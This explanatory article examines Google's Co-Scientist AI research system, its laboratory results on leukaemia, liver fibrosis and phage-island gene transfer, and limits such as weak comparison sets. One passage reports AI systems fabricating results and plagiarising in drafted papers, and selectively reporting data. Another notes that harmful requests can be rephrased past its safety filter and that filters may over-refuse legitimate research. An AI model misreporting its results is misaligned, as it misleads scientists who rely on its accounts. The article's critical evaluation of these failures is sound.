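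If a program forecasts 500 hospital admissions and the hospitals record 900, good writing cannot improve its score. Co-Scientist's tournament has no equivalent check. A score can still be misleading, because a search over thousands of programs may find one that fits the quirks of the test data and does worse on new data. Researchers can guard against this by holding back data that the search never uses. The greater limitation is that many scientific questions have no scoring rule. For example, a hypothesis about the cause of ALS has to be tested by experiment because there are no known answers to compare it with.

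### From proposing experiments to running them

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of AI in laboratory work, distinguishes between the quality of a proposal, the execution of an experiment and the physical confirmation of its result. In Co-Scientist's published leukaemia tests, the system made proposals, while human experts guided the work and prioritised the experiments. In August 2026 Google extended the system beyond making proposals. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that helps run experiments, writes and tests code, and drafts papers about the results.

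The laboratory work used a furnace for chemical vapour deposition, a process in which hot gases react and leave a thin solid layer on a surface. One task was to find a safer way to make an MXene, a material in sheets a few atoms thick that chemists usually produce by etching with hazardous chemicals. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising a report by The Decoder, there were 25 rounds of human feedback. The experiment produced a layered material that resembled the target in important ways, but the team has not confirmed its atomic structure.

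The system did better on the other furnace task, adapting recipes for three semiconductors (molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide) to the laboratory's equipment. Each grew as a crystal layer one molecule thick on the first attempt. TechFeed reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, controlled the equipment directly, and that preparing a recipe took minutes instead of days. People still had to load the samples, and the crystals were smaller and less even than those from fully optimised recipes.

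The experiment tested whether Co-Scientist could produce recipes that worked in a particular furnace, not whether it could discover a material, since laboratories were already growing all three this way. In the essay *Conjecture machines*, Google DeepMind observes that language models have plenty of written scientific knowledge but lack the craft that researchers acquire through years of practice and failure. Getting a particular furnace to work normally takes some of that craft, so three successes at the first attempt are impressive. Samuel Schmidgall, the paper's lead author, cautions that nobody knows whether the recipes would work in another laboratory.

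The system predicted the patterns that colonies of engineered *E. coli* bacteria would form at different concentrations of a chemical that switches on their added genes. Its predictions matched laboratory results for three of the four features of colony shape that the team measured, according to TechFeed. The results were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them. But the predictions filled in gaps between conditions for which the model already had images, and the researchers accept that they have not shown it can predict the behaviour of an unfamiliar system.

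People were least involved in the computing task. After the initial set-up, Co-Scientist worked by itself to design Agent_H, a program that answers medical questions. Agent_H classifies each question, generates many possible answers in parallel and refines them. It outscored six leading models on two versions of HealthBench, a benchmark in which a language model marks answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians.

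Three physicians then compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. They rated the answers in nine categories, and TechFeed reports a statistically significant advantage in only one, a lower risk of harm, which is arguably the most important. But nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive even if there were no real differences. The finding therefore needs repeating unless the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

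Scores from the automatic marker, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also agreed poorly with the physicians' scores throughout. Marking medical answers differs from comparing hypotheses, but both Agent_H's benchmark score and Co-Scientist's Elo ratings depend on a language model's assessment of quality. For Agent_H, the team could compare the model's scores with the physicians', and a large gain in the model's scores barely showed up in the physicians'.

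When a language model drafts a paper about its own experiments, it can describe a result that its code never produced. TechFeed gives fabrication rates of 80–100% for earlier automated research systems. Schmidgall and colleagues added penalties for fabrication and plagiarism, and a program that compares the numbers in a draft with the records of the code that ran. Thirty specialists then wrote 450 reviews of 150 draft papers without knowing which system had written each one.

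| Share of draft papers with the problem | Co-Scientist with the checks | Co-Scientist without them | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Near-plagiarised content | 16% | not given | 60% |

The drop from 46% to 4% is the most useful comparison, because only the checks differ. If the 150 papers were divided equally, 4% is two papers out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Checks that work on numbers are less useful for descriptions of methods. The software can look up a reported accuracy of 0.83 in a log, but no single log entry corresponds to a claim that the team repeated every run five times. Schmidgall lists mismatches between text and code as a remaining problem, along with selective reporting, in which every number in a draft is genuine but the unfavourable ones are missing.

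### Safeguards

Co-Scientist screens each research goal before starting and refuses those it classifies as dangerous. Because a harmless-looking goal can lead to a harmful idea, it also screens the hypotheses and keeps unsafe ones out of the tournament and the final results. Gottweis and colleagues tested the goal screening with 1,200 harmful requests that language models wrote on 40 topics, and reported that the system rejected them.

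Before the wider release in May 2026, Google DeepMind added independent evaluations of whether people could misuse the system for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes. It used the findings to build classifiers that flag unethical goals and hold back unsafe information.

TechFeed reports that the safety filter in the August version refused 98.7% of harmful research directions. About one in 77 got through, and someone set on misuse can rephrase a request and try again. A filter can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too much. Researchers who study dangerous infections or poisons need to ask questions that resemble harmful ones, so a useful test would also count how many of their legitimate goals the filter refuses.

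## What the laboratory tests of Co-Scientist show

Researchers have tested Co-Scientist's hypotheses in the laboratory on three biomedical problems. For leukaemia and liver fibrosis, they tested its proposals in new experiments on human cells. For a puzzle about how genes spread between bacteria, they already knew the answer but had not published it. All three tests used early versions of the system, and Google employees co-wrote the papers reporting them.

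### Leukaemia

Acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) is an aggressive cancer in which immature white blood cells multiply and disrupt normal blood production. Gottweis and colleagues looked for existing drugs that might treat it. They gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs to match with 34 types of cancer. Oncologists then read 30 of its top-ranked proposals for AML and chose five drugs to test, favouring those that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance to treatment.

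Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. Binimetinib's IC50, the concentration that halves cell growth or survival, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in three of the four AML cell lines and much higher in a non-leukaemia cell line.

It is hard to judge how good three out of five is, because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish and the team reported no comparison set, such as five drugs that oncologists had picked without the system or five drawn at random from the list. All three successful drugs already had some evidence behind them, and the oncologists' choice of five from 30 may explain much of the result. Cerivastatin is also a questionable candidate, because its maker withdrew it in 2001 after deaths from muscle breakdown.

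Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, did little on its own in an earlier phase II trial for people whose RAS-mutant AML had returned or resisted treatment after many other drugs. Co-Scientist suggested using it at the start of treatment instead. But when the team later asked which patients would suit the drug, the system proposed frail people who had already had many treatments, on the grounds that binimetinib avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. That may be true, but these patients seem very similar to those in the disappointing trial.

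The team then set a harder task, asking Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no preclinical evidence of working against it. The system received no expert feedback. Experts picked nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6 from the resulting list. The first two had little effect on the only AML cell line in which the team reports testing them. KIRA6, which blocks the protein IRE1α, inhibited leukaemia cells, but its effect varied widely.

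| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Control's IC50 divided by this line's |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM | 18 |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM | 1.25 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 nM | 1 |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM | 0.21 |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM | 0.10 |

A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare others, so the last column should be well above 1, as it is for KG-1a. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 were less sensitive than the control, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would do more damage to the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This is a reasonable idea to pursue, though it rests mostly on one cell line. KIRA6 is a research compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive. Other researchers had already studied its target,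 IRE1α, in AML, and Co-Scientist rated the novelty of the hypothesis as moderate.

Drug combinations are a better use for a system like this because there are far too many to screen. A list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three. The team tested seven combinations that Co-Scientist proposed, looking for synergy, where drugs together do more than their separate effects would predict. Most were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells. In KG-1a cells the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other. Again, the team did not test combinations chosen another way for comparison.

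When Google announced the first leukaemia results in February 2025, the pathologist Favia Dubyk told TechCrunch that they were too vague for a legitimate scientist to take seriously, according to Futurism. The 2026 paper is much more specific about doses and cell lines. It calls the experiments a viability check and acknowledges that a drug that works in a dish can fail in a patient because the body breaks it down, it harms other organs, or the cancer's surroundings protect the cancer.

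### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is scarring that forms when signals in a damaged liver, such as the protein TGFβ, turn certain cells into myofibroblasts, which produce too much collagen. Gary Peltz, a medical researcher at Stanford, asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to fibrosis and which drugs might stop it.

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Co-Scientist suggested three drug targets: a family of enzymes called histone deacetylases (HDACs), and the proteins BRD4 and DNMT1. For comparison, Peltz chose two targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

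The Stanford team tested them in organoids, small clusters of several types of liver cell grown from human stem cells. The team had engineered the stem cells so that any cell making collagen also made a fluorescent protein. They added TGFβ and a drug at the same time, then used a microscope to measure fluorescence, a sign of scarring, and to count cell nuclei, a check for toxicity. Across the whole study, they compared 25 drugs in 16,333 organoids.

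Vorinostat, a cancer drug that inhibits HDACs, and all three BRD4 inhibitors blocked fibrosis without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 inhibitor was toxic and did not reduce fibrosis. Neither of the drugs for Peltz's targets worked. Vorinostat also reduced the changes TGFβ caused in the packaging of the cells' DNA by 91%, compared with 43% for a BRD4 inhibitor. Organoids treated with vorinostat had more of the cells that do the liver's main work.

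Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of the scientist's two did, but this is a very small result. If exactly two of the five targets work, there are ten possible pairs, and three of those pairs are entirely on Co-Scientist's list, so luck alone would produce this result 30% of the time. The comparison was also with one scientist's choices, and another liver specialist might well have picked HDACs.

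The laboratory evidence for vorinostat is stronger than the evidence that Co-Scientist chooses targets better than Peltz does. Several kinds of measurement gave consistent results, and three drugs that the laboratory already knew to be antifibrotic worked again, as expected. But the laboratory added vorinostat together with TGFβ, so the experiment showed that it could prevent scarring, whereas most patients would need a drug that treats existing scars. Peltz said in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) that his laboratory was now testing whether vorinostat can do this. The organoids also had no immune cells, which play a large part in many liver diseases.

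Other researchers objected that none of this was new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said in the *New Scientist* article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* that "the drugs identified are all well established to be antifibrotic." Shuang Wang, a liver disease researcher at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, called the suggestions "pretty common sense" in Jones (2025), *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists?*, in *Nature*. Vivek Natarajan of Google replied that things can look obvious in hindsight.

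Peltz searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found more than 180,000 on liver fibrosis. Seven mentioned vorinostat, and only two of those had directly tested it. His own choices, which failed, had much more support.

O'Reilly has the stronger argument on novelty. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but in the next sentence they cite studies in which it reduced liver injury and fibrosis in rodents. Searching for one drug's name also misses work on other drugs that inhibit the same enzymes. Still, Peltz's numbers show that vorinostat was a neglected candidate. A system that correctly picks a neglected option over better-known ones is useful to a laboratory even if the option has already been published.

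Google gave a small amount of money for the tests, and its employees helped analyse the data. The Stanford team did the laboratory work.

### How genes travel between bacteria

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head, called a capsid, is packed with DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail can attach to only a narrow range of bacteria, often a single species.

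A capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal island (cf-PICI) is a stretch of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that parasitizes phages and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. When a phage becomes active in the same cell, the island copies itself, builds its own small capsids and packs its DNA into them. It cannot build tails, so it takes them from phages.

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how these islands spread between bacterial species. They had found nearly identical copies of one island in seven species, which is odd because the islands depend on tails that attach only to certain bacteria. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the islands release capsids without tails. Outside the cell, these capsids join with loose tails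 from phages that infect other species, and the tail determines which bacterium receives the DNA. In one experiment, the team mixed tailless capsids from *Klebsiella* with phage tails from *E. coli* and tested whether the islands could enter other species.

Before publishing this, the team asked Co-Scientist how the islands spread across species. Within two days it returned a ranked list of explanations, the first of which was that the islands' capsids interact with the tails of many different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) explains that Imperial had held the study back because of a pending patent, so the system could not have read the result.

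Co-Scientist's background material did, however, include a closely related paper from Penadés's own group, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*. The paper showed that the islands make everything they need except the tail, and that they occur in two very different groups of bacteria. The team had not worked out where the tails could come from. At the time, they assumed that an island could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell.

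Given that paper, the remaining reasoning is short. The islands take only tails, tails determine which species a phage can enter, and the same island turns up in many species, so it must use many kinds of tail. An assumption kept the human researchers from reaching this conclusion, and Co-Scientist either lacked that assumption or did not apply it. Penadés told *New Scientist* that "everything was already published, but in different bits." He told Jones that the system had made "an obvious correlation" but that this should still count as a successful new hypothesis.

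*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) compared Co-Scientist with several other AI models, which should also have found the hypothesis if it was obvious. According to thinkmicrobe's *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a microbial ecologist's account of the paper, seven other systems received the same information, including OpenAI's deep research tool, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and none suggested an interaction between capsids and tails. Penadés added that some failed even when given the paper that described the answer. This is good evidence that Co-Scientist did something the ordinary models of early 2025 did not. But Co-Scientist ran for days while the others took minutes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its team of agents from the effect of much more computation.

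Google's account of the time saved is less convincing. Google DeepMind contrasts the system's two days with most of a decade of work by Penadés's team, and suggests that the insight would have saved them years. But the team spent part of that decade discovering that the islands make their own capsids, which Co-Scientist learned from the 2023 paper. He and colleagues also say in their introduction that they first hypothesized that the capsids might join other phages' tails, and then investigated. Scientists often simplify the order of events in their papers, so this may not be exactly what happened. If it is, Co-Scientist would have saved the team little of its time in the laboratory.

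The four lower-ranked answers may turn out to be more interesting, because nobody knew in advance whether one of them was correct. Penadés said that all four made sense, and that his group had never thought of that one and was now working on it.

### Does joining the dots count as discovery?

The case for counting a new combination of published facts as a discovery is that scientists make such discoveries all the time. A chemist who notices that a method from another field solves her problem still gets credit for the solution. Penadés's group knew the islands better than anyone and had written the key paper, but an assumption had led it away from the answer. A system that draws on the same papers can be valuable because it doesn't share the group's assumptions.

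The sceptics' best reply is that Co-Scientist's hypotheses about the islands were too vague. thinkmicrobe found that they read more like research directions. A laboratory could use "Capsids interact with diverse tails" to decide where to look, but the statement doesn't predict a specific finding. "Capsids leave the cell without tails and pick up loose ones outside" does, so an experiment can easily prove it wrong. Vaguer hypotheses are easier to count as matches afterwards. thinkmicrobe also acknowledges that the ideas are testable and that the vagueness may come from how the paper reported the output.

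The bacterial test shows that Co-Scientist can make a correct connection that experts had not published. The test used only one question, chosen because the answer was known, so it cannot show how often Co-Scientist makes such connections.

### Are ideas what scientists lack?

Soon after the launch in 2025, Sarah Beery, a computer vision researcher at MIT, doubted that scientists wanted a system for generating hypotheses. Lana Sinapayen, an AI researcher at Sony, said that coming up with hypotheses was the most fun part of her job and asked why she would hand it over and keep only the hard work.

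Ritu Raman, a tissue engineer at MIT, found a use for Co-Scientist. Her team had discovered that exercised muscle cells help neurons grow, and she wondered whether this mattered for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease outside her field. The system gave her 20 experimental approaches. Many needed skills she did not have, but one was to collect the molecules that healthy and diseased muscle cells release and feed them to neurons. Raman told Jones that she could have thought of this herself, but the system gave her confidence that she was not making a mistake or repeating someone else's work. Google paid for the experiment, which was still going on in July 2025.

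Google DeepMind now partly agrees with Beery. In its July 2026 essay, it accepts that most scientists have plenty of ideas but have difficulty knowing which to pursue. It argues that AI agents are making hypotheses easy to produce while tests remain slow and expensive, so testing is becoming the bottleneck. Peltz also expects this, and sees money for experiments as the main limit.

In 2026, AI systems proved major open results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean without anyone running an experiment. This settled whether AI can make important discoveries in mathematics. The dispute over Co-Scientist is about biology, where cells take weeks to grow and a clinical trial takes years.

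If testing is the bottleneck, the number of hypotheses matters much less than the share that are right. Suppose that one in ten is right and each takes six months to test. A laboratory that tests them one at a time will wait five years, on average, for a success. A thousand more hypotheses of the same quality will not shorten the wait, but a system that raises the share to one in five will halve it. The missing comparison set in the leukaemia work is therefore a serious gap, because without it we cannot tell whether Co-Scientist raised the share of drugs that worked.

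Google DeepMind proposes more public funding for laboratories and automated experiments, though it concedes that automated experiments are expensive and suit only some fields. It has set up a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and is giving outside scientists access to Co-Scientist and funding to test its suggestions.

### Could AI narrow what science studies?

A tool can help individual scientists but harm science as a whole if it leads them all to study the same things. Hao and colleagues found signs of this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), which examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but as a group they covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. One likely reason is that AI works best where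 data is already plentiful. However, most of the papers predate systems like Co-Scientist, and the researchers who adopted AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The same may be true of Co-Scientist. It relies on open-access papers, so it misses work behind paywalls and has little access to failed experiments that scientists never publish. If a hundred laboratories ask it about liver fibrosis, they may get similar lists. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems could make research directions more alike.

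In one laboratory's fibrosis test, however, Peltz chose the targets that had more papers about them, while Co-Scientist suggested a drug that almost nobody had tried on the disease. Raman thinks much depends on who reads the output, since another scientist with the same 20 suggestions might have run a different experiment.
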